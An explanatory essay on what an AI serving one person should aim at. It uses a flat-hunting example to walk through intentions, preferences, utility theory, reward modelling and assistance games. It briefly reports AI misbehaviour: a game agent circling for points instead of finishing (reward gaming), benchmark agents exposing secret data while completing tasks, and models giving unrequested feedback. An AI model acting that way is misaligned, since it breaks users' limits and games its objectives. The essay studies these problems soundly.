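# Intentions, preferences and later judgement: what an AI that serves one person should aim at

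## What can an AI aim at when it serves one person?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with a standard that people choose, such as their instructions, wishes or values. Much of the writing on it concerns whole societies, whose members want different things. In the simplest case, one AI acts for one person, called the principal. The AI might be an assistant that answers letters, books trains and looks for somewhere to live.

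Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what has to be aligned and with what. For an assistant that serves one person, the first is fairly easy to specify, but the second, the alignment target, is harder.

### Reaching a target and choosing one

Researchers commonly divide the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is getting a system to pursue a given target reliably. The other part is choosing the target, which Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls normative because it concerns what the system ought to do. His example of a technical failure is an AI that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles collecting points, without ever finishing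 the race. The designers knew what they wanted, but the score didn't measure it. Even if the engineering worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether an assistant should book the holiday a person asks for or the one they would enjoy more.

Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical part first and add the values afterwards. He looks mainly at reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This method suits targets that resemble a quantity to be maximised, but it is less clear how to use it for targets like "respect her rights" or "give her enough and then stop".

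Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, reaches a similar view by looking at practice. A target begins as a loose idea, becomes a detailed specification, and ends as an encoding, meaning the data and prompts used in training. In early work, Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, skipped the detailed specification. It wanted a "helpful and harmless" assistant and had crowd workers rate answers for both qualities, so "helpful" came to mean largely whatever those workers rated highly.

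A designer who lets the AI learn its target from examples of human conduct still faces this choice. As Gabriel notes, somebody has to decide whose conduct the system learns from and which data count. An AI that serves one person can learn from that person's conduct, but the designer must still choose which of it counts. For example, the same person may draw up a budget on Sunday and break it on Thursday, and these two actions suggest different targets.

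Choosing what to aim at is hard even when an AI serves only one person. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology and economics to argue that a person's wants come in layers: momentary urges, practical goals, longer commitments tied to the person's sense of who they are, and abstract values such as security or achievement. These layers can conflict at the same moment, so aiming to do what the person wants doesn't settle which layer the assistant should serve.

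### Ana looks for a flat

Ana has half decided to take a job in another city. She tells her assistant to find her a flat there for under 1,200 pounds a month by Friday.

The errand is ordinary. *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) reports from California that chatbots already suggest properties to renters, answer their questions and book viewings. Ana's state of mind is also ordinary, but it contains several things that are easy to confuse.

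Her instruction is the literal content of what she said. Her intention is what she has settled on as part of a plan, which is to have somewhere to live when she arrives, if she goes. The plan is unfinished, since she has not accepted the job or thought about how long a lease to sign. She prefers a lower rent and light rooms, but she has no firm preference between moving and staying. Her tastes will also change if she moves. She now wants quiet and a garden, but after a year in the new city she may care much more about being near the centre.

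### Gabriel's six candidates

Gabriel distinguished six things an AI could align with. He drew up the list mainly for one person and one agent, and addressed the problem of groups afterwards. The definitions below follow his, and the examples come from Ana.

- Instructions: the AI does what the principal tells it to do. It finds Ana a flat at 1,195 pounds, available by Friday, with no working kitchen.
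- Expressed intentions: the AI does what the principal means by what they say. It passes over that flat, since Ana plainly meant somewhere she could live.
- Revealed preferences: the AI does what the principal's behaviour shows they prefer. Ana keeps opening listings near the park and closing the others, so it searches near the park.
- Informed preferences: the AI does what the principal would want if they were rational and informed. Freight trains pass behind Ana's favourite street all night. She does not know this, and the AI drops the street.
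- Interest or well-being: the AI does what is objectively best for the principal. It favours a flat near Ana's one old friend in the city, because company is good for people, though Ana never mentioned it.
- Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. It refuses to forge a landlord's reference, even if the forgery would secure the flat.

Gabriel introduces each candidate to fix a fault in the one before. Literal obedience can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". An AI that follows the person's intentions avoids such accidents. But a person can intend something foolish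 because they have the facts wrong, or may have formed no intention about the matter in hand. Behaviour provides evidence on more questions, but people also act out of addiction, or without knowing how their choice will affect them.

Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning removes many of those errors but does not change a person's ends, so a well-informed principal may still want to harm themselves. An AI that aims at the principal's interests would not help with that, but interests do not settle what anyone is entitled to, since stealing may be in a person's interest. Gabriel ultimately favours moral principles that let the principal direct the AI within limits, and then asks who should choose those principles.

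When an AI serves a single principal, much of the argument is about intentions and preferences. An intention-aligned AI tries to do what the principal intends it to do. A preference-aligned AI tries to bring about what the principal prefers, whether or not they asked for it. The literature mostly calls the first aim "intent alignment" and the second "preference matching".

Gabriel's list leaves out one possible aim, the judgement Ana will actually make later when she looks back on what the assistant did. This is close to her informed preferences, but not the same. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well, which she may never do. Next year she will be better informed on some points but no wiser on others, and her tastes may have changed.

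### What a preference is

In ordinary speech, "preference" covers almost any liking. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparison in which someone favours one thing over another. Wanting a garden doesn't count as a preference in this sense unless the person compares options, for example by favouring a flat with a garden and a long commute over one with neither. A person who compares two options and finds them equally good is indifferent between them.

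Theorists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that two rankings with an option in common can imply a third. If Ana finds the garden flat at least as good as the canal flat, and the canal flat at least as good as the basement, then she finds the garden flat at least as good as the basement.

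Where both hold, it becomes possible to write the preferences down as numbers. A utility function u gives each option a number such that

u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B.

Engineers call such a function a reward function when they use it to train an AI. In this simplest version, the numbers only rank the options, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for Ana's three flats carry the same information as 300, 20 and 1.

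An assistant often needs to know how much better one option is than another, because it has to take chances on the principal's behalf. The standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, asks about gambles. Set the garden flat at 1 and the basement at 0. Suppose Ana would be equally content with the canal flat for certain and with a gamble that gives her the garden flat with probability 0.7 and the basement otherwise. The canal flat then has the value of the gamble:

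u(canal) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

So if the assistant can either secure the canal flat today or hold out for the garden flat and risk ending up with the basement, it should hold out only if its chance of getting the garden flat is better than 70 per cent.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. She has A again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of the trades she has already made, and critics can reject this assumption.

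Completeness is the more doubtful assumption for Ana. She does not prefer moving to staying or staying to moving, and she is not indifferent between them. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, and the unranked pair is called a preferential gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people often get by without complete preferences. For example, someone who knows which of five things they like best does not need to rank the other four. Ana's gap is more of a problem because moving and staying are her two main options.

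A utility function cannot record that Ana has no ranking between moving and staying. If the assistant gives the two options different numbers, it credits her with a preference she does not have. If it gives them the same number, it credits her with judging them equally good, which she has not done either. The technical and normative problems are connected here, because a training method that needs a number for every outcome will supply a ranking where the principal has none.

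### Gaps, change and influence

Suppose that on Thursday the assistant finds a good flat at 1,150 pounds, and the landlord wants a non-refundable deposit. The assistant has done what Ana asked, which was to find a flat. Whether to pay depends on whether she is going, and she has not decided. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) treats determining what people in fact want as a separate problem. An assistant can sometimes solve that problem by asking or watching. But if Ana's preferences have a gap here, more research may not help, because there may be no fact to find. Intentions have gaps too. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people make plans in outline and fill them in as they go, and infers that an AI working at speed could reach choices for which the plan gives incomplete guidance.

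The second difficulty is that Ana's preferences may change. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. The effect appears most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, and Ana's is both, so she may be glad of her choice whether she moves or stays. The assistant cannot wait to see which preference she ends up with and then serve it, because what it does this week helps to determine that preference. Her past preferences don't settle what it should aim at either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system which learns only from a person's historical preferences puts all the weight on their past selves and none on their future ones.

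Influence is a change in the principal's preferences that would not have happened without the AI. A year among new colleagues would change Ana's tastes even if a friend had found her the flat, so that change is not influence. But the assistant picks ten listings out of several hundred, orders them and describes them, and those choices can influence her. If it puts three sunny flats by the river first, Ana may begin to lean towards the move.

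Even the wording of a question can affect what a person prefers. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds are identical. An assistant that asks Ana what she would gain by moving may get a different answer from one that asks what she would lose. Großmann calls the general problem "performative target shift", meaning that the system's actions alter the preferences by which people will later evaluate it. If an assistant made Ana keen to move and then helped her do it, she would judge it favourably because of preferences it had helped to create.

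### A live dispute

Researchers have not agreed on a target, and many do not say which one they mean. According to *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for them.

Großmann goes further and argues that human intentions and values do not define a unique, fixed target. He is particularly wary of intention because nobody can observe it directly and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After a bad result, people can describe almost anything as unintended. If Ana hates the flat, it is easy to conclude that the assistant misread her, even if it did what she had in mind on Monday. Großmann therefore wants the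 target fixed before the AI acts, which is hard to reconcile with any proposal to judge an assistant by what its user thinks afterwards.

A workshop paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), objects instead to using preferences as the objective. It argues that even coherent human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, and it proposes competence as the objective, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Because the argument is about societies, it has less force when an assistant helps a tenant choose a neighbourhood, a choice that threatens nobody.

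Companies that build assistants have had to choose what their models should aim at before there is agreement on the question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's own goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models are meant to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and to respect the spirit of those instructions as well as the letter.

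Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view of the person. It asks Claude to attend to what users ask for, the deeper goals behind the request, the standards they would not think to mention, their right to decide about their own lives, and their long-term well-being. Ana's request calls for a shortlist by Friday, but her deeper goal depends on a job she may turn down. The assistant might ask whether she is sure, out of concern for her well-being, but ask only once and then get on with the search, out of respect for her right to decide. The constitution leaves the balance to Claude's judgement.

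## What does it mean to align an AI with a person's intentions?

Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which he wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI. He defined an AI A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment".

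The "intent" in that name is the AI's, since the definition concerns what the AI is trying to do. What H "wants it to do" is only part of what H wants. Ana wants her mother to have a good birthday, but she doesn't want the assistant that is looking for flats to organise a party. If it organised one anyway, it would be serving one of her preferences but not doing anything she wanted it to do.

### Trying to do the right thing

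Christiano imagines a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what a person, H, wants. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that H would mind it. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned in Christiano's sense, which concerns motive rather than knowledge or skill. An aligned AI doesn't have to know which thing is right, but it tries to work that out and may get it wrong.

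Christiano's example is an AI that buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of a sentence like "the AI is trying to do what H wants". On the *de dicto* reading, the AI's aim is "do what H wants", whatever that turns out to be. On the *de re* reading, the AI is trying to do the particular thing H wants, which here is buying oranges. The AI that buys apples fits the first reading but not the second. Christiano intends the first, partly because he thinks the broader definition brings in less urgent problems.

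The distinction matters because the two readings predict different behaviour once the AI learns of its mistake. If it aims to do what H wants, learning that H wants oranges gives it a reason to go back to the shop. An AI that simply aimed to buy apples would have no such reason. The two AIs would still have different aims if H had wanted apples all along, but nobody would have noticed a problem.

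It is harder to distinguish a mistake about H's wishes from a different aim. If Ana's assistant keeps sending her houses to buy, it may be badly wrong about what she wants or it may be pursuing something else, and its output alone won't always show which. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise. He rejects defining what an AI is "trying" to do as the objective its training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproduction and people do not generally aim at that. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying".

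### Bratman's account of intention

One way to make "what H wants it to do" more exact is to read it as what H intends. The most influential account of intention for this purpose is Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. His later summary, *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), uses the example of a man who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

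The intention settles a question. The man may have had reasons to stay until Monday, but he has stopped weighing them. Even a very strong desire would leave the question open. People can also settle a question without preferring the option they choose. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman observes that they sometimes pick one of several options they find equally attractive.

Once a person has settled on a plan, he normally won't reconsider it unless something relevant changes. Deliberation takes time, and other people arrange their plans around his, so a plan he reconsidered every hour would be of little use. Some news obliges him to think again, such as learning that his flight has been cancelled, while other news only gives him a reason to consider it. Bratman describes someone who has chosen the theatre over a concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. This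 person might have chosen differently had they known the price, but it may still be reasonable for them to go in, because rethinking the evening also takes time and effort.

The intention must also fit with the man's other plans and beliefs. He needs to get to the airport and could take an afternoon limousine, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. He therefore rules out the limousine before comparing prices. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility".

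Finally, the plan is partial. It leaves him to choose between a taxi and a bus after he has seen his friend, which he does by weighing speed and convenience against cost. So his preferences matter, but only for choosing among the options his plans leave open.

Philosophers dispute how strict the demand for consistency is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that some regard it as a "myth", and that people may sensibly pursue two incompatible goals in the hope of achieving one. An assistant doesn't need to resolve most of this dispute, because it only needs to know that people usually try to make their plans fit together. But if two of Ana's plans conflict, it shouldn't assume that one of them is a mistake.

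### What Ana has settled

Ana intends to have somewhere to live if she goes. This intention determines the city, the rough date and the kind of thing she is looking for.

Her intention rules out more than she mentioned. Suppose the assistant knows from her calendar that her sister will be staying with her for the first two months. A studio with one bed is then ruled out, although it meets every condition in her message. A lease that starts immediately is doubtful because it would commit her to a move she has not decided on.

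It leaves open the neighbourhood, the length of the lease, and whether the flat is furnished. She has preferences about some of these, which the assistant could discover, and may have no view yet on others.

Bratman's account also suggests when the assistant should consult her again. If it finds that nothing in the city costs less than 1,200 pounds, she has to reconsider, because she cannot sensibly keep intending to do what she believes is impossible. A slightly nicer flat at 1,230 pounds might lead her to raise the limit, but if the assistant reopened the budget for every such listing, she would get little benefit from having set one.

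### From an instruction to an intention

To infer Ana's intention from her words, an assistant has to ask what plan would make sense of them. That is how it knows to rule out the flat without a kitchen. It can then discard any readings that clash with what it knows of her other plans. If the next step is the same under every remaining reading, it can take that step without knowing which reading is correct. Gabriel points out that inferring an intention may require the assistant to understand the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning, and to know about preferences and values that are not part of the intention.

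When the remaining readings lead to different steps, the assistant has to guess or ask. Christiano would have it consider how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. In *LHAW*, a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the person, delays the work, and reduces trust if the assistant does it too often. They suggest asking when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks.

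A small calculation shows how this works. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L the cost to Ana of a wrong guess, and c the cost to her of a question. If she is sure to give a useful answer, the assistant should ask when

p × L > c.

Suppose the assistant is 80 per cent confident that Ana wants a furnished flat. If it is wrong, she will waste three hours on viewings. Answering a question would take her five minutes, including the interruption. Guessing would waste 0.2 × 180 = 36 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. It should ask unless it is more than about 97 per cent confident, because 5/180 is just under 3 per cent. But if it is unsure whether she would like the shortlist as a table or a map, it should just pick one. The wrong format would waste perhaps two minutes, so even with a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, guessing would waste only one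 minute on average.

The same uncertainty can justify asking a precise question but not a vague one. "Do you have any other requirements?" might get the missing fact from Ana only one time in ten, so the expected saving falls to 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 minutes, which is less time than the question takes.

### How well language models infer intent

Language models can often infer what a person needs beyond the literal wording of a request, even without a special step for doing so. *AURA* (2026) describes a test with 100 queries, each with a need that its wording did not state. A model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met that need. Literal answers scored 0.223, and an ordinary agent with no special step for inferring intent scored 0.733. Adding such a step raised the score to 0.804, but a further test found no statistically clear benefit from the step when the prompt contained no worked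 examples.

A model may also detect what a person wants and then fail to act on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave six small open models pairs of messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair ended in the same words, but an earlier clause showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two intents apart. It did so perfectly in all six models, even on phrasings it had not seen, while a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, three of the models gave it only 57 to 65 per cent of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three gave recognition 82 to 93 per cent of the time.

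This matters for Christiano's definition because it separates knowing what the user wants from trying to do it. If a model has this information and gives unwanted advice anyway, teaching it more about the user won't fix the problem. Kwon raised the three weaker models' rates to between 85 and 98 per cent by adjusting their activations along a direction closely related to the intent. Finding the information with a probe doesn't show that the model was trying to do something else, and results from small models may not hold for the largest ones.

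Inferring a user's goals is harder when the user is mistaken about the situation. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, built 500 planning problems in which a person had several goals but stated only some of them, because they had false beliefs about what a robot knew and could do. Language models saw the person's plan and what the person and the robot each believed about the world, and had to name all the goals. With the better prompt, the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 44 to 75 per cent of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem, and identified the exact set of hidden goals in 15 to 56 per cent of cases. No model asked a question unprompted, though the instruction to name the goals gave them little encouragement to ask. When prompted to question a simulated user, the models did much better on some types of problem.

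Developers can also train for intent directly. The method of Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, starts from direct preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. It adds a module that predicts the intent I behind a prompt, and rewards an answer y for resembling it:

new reward = old reward + λ × sim(y, I),

where sim measures the resemblance and λ sets how much it counts. On the authors' test of cultural and community preferences, the older model GPT2-Large reached a win rate of 68.1 per cent, against 58.6 with the standard technique. When they replaced the predicted intent with a fixed average one, the rate fell to 58.4, so the prediction accounts for nearly all of the gain.

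The added term rewards similarity to the intent the module predicts, so a wrong prediction pushes the model towards the wrong answer. One of the paper's examples asks which drink probably caused a man's liver disease, and the method is supposed to use the cultural context suggested by his name, Ali Khalid. That may improve results across a population, but an assistant that serves one man needs to know what he drinks. Wang and colleagues warn that inferring intent poorly could amplify stereotypes.

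### Whether they ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments on asking. It uses seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. One version is complete, and each of the other six leaves the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five recent models, each running in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), made 20,160 attempts in all. The table gives percentages of attempts.

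| Version of the task | Finished | Finished within the constraints | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left its task unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each attempt that included a question with the same system's average on the complete version. The success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when a constraint was missing, because so few agents had asked.

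The zero in the last row is partly built into the test, since the agents could not know about a rule that nobody had told them. But a careful person might have guessed some of the unstated rules, such as leaving secret material alone. In a subset of 141 attempts by one model in one harness, 84 per cent finished the task and exposed secret or internal data along the way. A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, because the request still looks complete. In Bratman's terms, the agents sometimes noticed that they didn't know what the user was planning, but they hardly ever checked which options the user's other plans ruled out. Ana could easily have this problem if she forgot to say that her bank statements shouldn't go to every letting agency in the city.

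A vague instruction can also mislead an agent more than one that leaves the detail out. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about a phrase like "the file", whereas deleting the detail could make them notice that it was missing. Similarly, in AM-Bench, agents asked for clarification more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous.

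Asking the user can help a great deal when the user has the answer. Pu and colleagues took one set of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could do and removed two pieces of information from each. The model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 38.7 per cent of the tasks without asking questions, and on 80.6 per cent when it could question a simulated user. The simulated user knew exactly what was missing, which real users often don't.

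Some AI systems ask far more questions than others, and those that ask may do so late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on three models from 2025, each given office tasks with incomplete instructions in 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43 per cent of the way through its actions, and Claude's came halfway through. An assistant that asked this late might have contacted a dozen landlords before it asked Ana about furniture. The harness a model runs in also affects how often it asks. In AM-Bench, agents in one harness asked questions in 26.6 per cent of the tasks with incomplete instructions, and agents in the other three asked in about 10 per cent.

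Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask clarifying questions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore use separate rewards to train when to ask and how to ask. For when to ask, the model gains or loses reward depending on whether the query was ambiguous. The reward for how to ask uses a second model to measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes once the user has replied. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as questions accumulated. A clarifier trained for that study matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

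### Choices without an intention, and mistaken intentions

Gabriel thinks it right to close the gap between instructions and intentions, but he doubts that this is enough, partly because a fast system will face choices that its principal's plans don't cover. The natural reply is that an aligned assistant would ask, or fall back on the principal's wider plan.

The assistant can't settle every choice by asking. If the search for a flat involves 200 small choices and each question takes five minutes, Ana will spend nearly seventeen hours answering, and she might as well look for the flat herself. Her wider plan helps more, because it rules out many options and shows that many of the differences between the rest hardly matter. Where the differences do matter, the assistant has to weigh her preferences, as Bratman's traveller does when choosing between the taxi and the bus. An intention-aligned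 AI therefore needs to know a good deal about what its principal prefers, though it uses that knowledge only to choose among the options that the intention leaves open.

The reply fails for choices that are urgent, hard to reverse and outside the plan. Suppose the landlord demands the non-refundable deposit within ten minutes, and Ana is on a plane. If the assistant can't get more time, her intentions don't settle whether it should pay. Such cases are probably rare in a search for a flat, but a system that trades shares or defends a computer network could face them all day.

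Gabriel's other objection is that intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful. Misinformed intentions are the easiest to handle. If Ana intends to commute on a railway line that closes in March, the assistant can tell her about the closure, which serves her wider plan of getting to work.

Irrational intentions need more care, because a reasonable intention can easily look irrational. Suppose Ana has chosen a flat and booked a van, and a slightly better flat comes up the night before she signs. She might switch if she compared them properly, but that doesn't show that she ought to compare them. The comparison would take her a day and upset her other arrangements, so on Bratman's account she can reasonably stick to her choice.

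Asking the user to confirm her intentions doesn't help when they are harmful. Suppose Ana plans to hide from the landlord that three friends will be sharing the flat. She has her facts right, the deception fits her other plans, and if the assistant asks whether she means it, she will say yes. An AI that helps her is doing what she wants, so it counts as aligned under Christiano's definition, which he never meant to cover the question of what is right. A reason to refuse has to come from something other than her intentions, and Gabriel accordingly concludes that there may be grounds for limiting the role of intentions, however well an AI can follow them.

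## What does it mean to align an AI with a person's preferences?

When Ana's intentions leave a choice open, her assistant has to weigh what she prefers. A preference-aligned AI weighs her preferences from the start, and treats her instructions mainly as evidence of them. When Ana asks for a flat under 1,200 pounds, the assistant learns something about how much she cares about money, and combines it with whatever else it knows.

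To act on a person's preferences, an assistant needs an estimate of her utility function, which she couldn't write down herself. It can ask her to compare options, infer her preferences from what she does, or learn about them while it helps her.

### Learning from comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two things they like better than to give each a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, and then used reinforcement learning to train the robot to earn high scores. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward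 function is hard to write by hand.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that the person chooses A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose the model scores the garden flat 2 and the canal flat 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that Ana will choose the garden flat with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and it adjusts them more after a choice to which the formula gave a low probability. If Ana picks the canal flat, the adjustment in its favour is about 2.7 times as large as the adjustment in the garden flat's favour would have been if she had picked that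 one.

Predictions depend only on the difference between the two options' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same amount to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score doesn't measure how good an option is in absolute terms. For example, two dreadful flats could score 102 and 101.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only differences in that number affect the choice, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who makes them. Real choices often violate these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues allowed for one departure by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people can slip even on an easy comparison. They also let people say they couldn't compare two clips, and left those pairs out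 of the data.

Developers later applied the method to language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated November 2026) describes it as now one of several ways to train a model after it has learned to predict text. Developers also train models on example answers and reward them for solutions that a program can check. Comparisons mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to specify. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes another way to calculate rewards, in which an answer is scored against several written criteria and the weighted scores are added up. A rubric for Ana's flats might give half the weight to light and the rest to quiet and rent. The rubric makes the standard visible, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

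### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, infers a reward function from what a person does. Ana doesn't have to answer any questions, but her choices can be ambiguous. Suppose she rents a flat with a garden near her office, and turns down one that has no garden and is far away. Either of these utility functions would explain her choice:

u₁ = 1 if the flat has a garden, and 0 otherwise  
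u₂ = 1 if the flat is near the office, and 0 otherwise

The two functions give opposite advice when Ana has to choose between a distant flat with a garden and a nearby one without. Watching her choose would rule out one of the functions, but others would remain. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that, without some limit on the function's form, one can always assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person did. Such a function fits the person's past choices perfectly but doesn't help predict new ones.

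People also make mistakes, which creates a more serious problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

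p(R) = π.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, or way of turning rewards into actions, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If Ana spends her evenings looking at flats she can't afford, she may enjoy looking, or she may want to find a home and be going about it badly. Even an AI that could predict her every action in every situation couldn't tell which was true from that alone.

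Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that she always wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. Another is that she always wants to do the opposite and fails every time. Neither takes much more information to describe than the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account has to specify her biases in detail. Even for a realistic account, there is another of about the same complexity in which her preferences are reversed and she chooses actions that work against them.

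The AI therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, and it can't get these from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree that a friend is making a mistake.

Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people's mistakes are random. In their standard model, the probability of a choice c is proportional to e^(β × U(c)), where U(c) is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models, so their training relies on the same assumption. The model works badly when mistakes are systematic. If Ana puts off ringing landlords every evening, each delay counts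 as further evidence that she doesn't want to ring them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An AI would then give more weight to a choice Ana made after a week's thought than to one she made on the bus. This assumption is more plausible but still normative, and it seems to suit hurried choices better than compulsive ones.

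### Learning while helping

An AI that learns from ratings has an incentive to get good ratings, which is not quite the same as helping. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that raters can be fooled, and that training a model to produce one highly rated reply gives it little reason to ask what the user wants. The paper favours assistance games, an approach best known from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, rather than to get coffee for itself.

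Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

1. The robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely, so its average estimate is 1/2.
2. The person makes two items. The robot expects two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The person makes two staples.
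3. The robot infers that θ is below 1/3, and its average estimate falls to 1/6.
4. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of both. On its new estimate, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, the mixed batch 50, and 90 paperclips 15. It makes the staples.

In a longer game, the person can react to what the robot has made, and the robot updates its estimate again. The robot can also ask questions. An AI that is unsure of the person's reward function can have a reason to let them switch it off.

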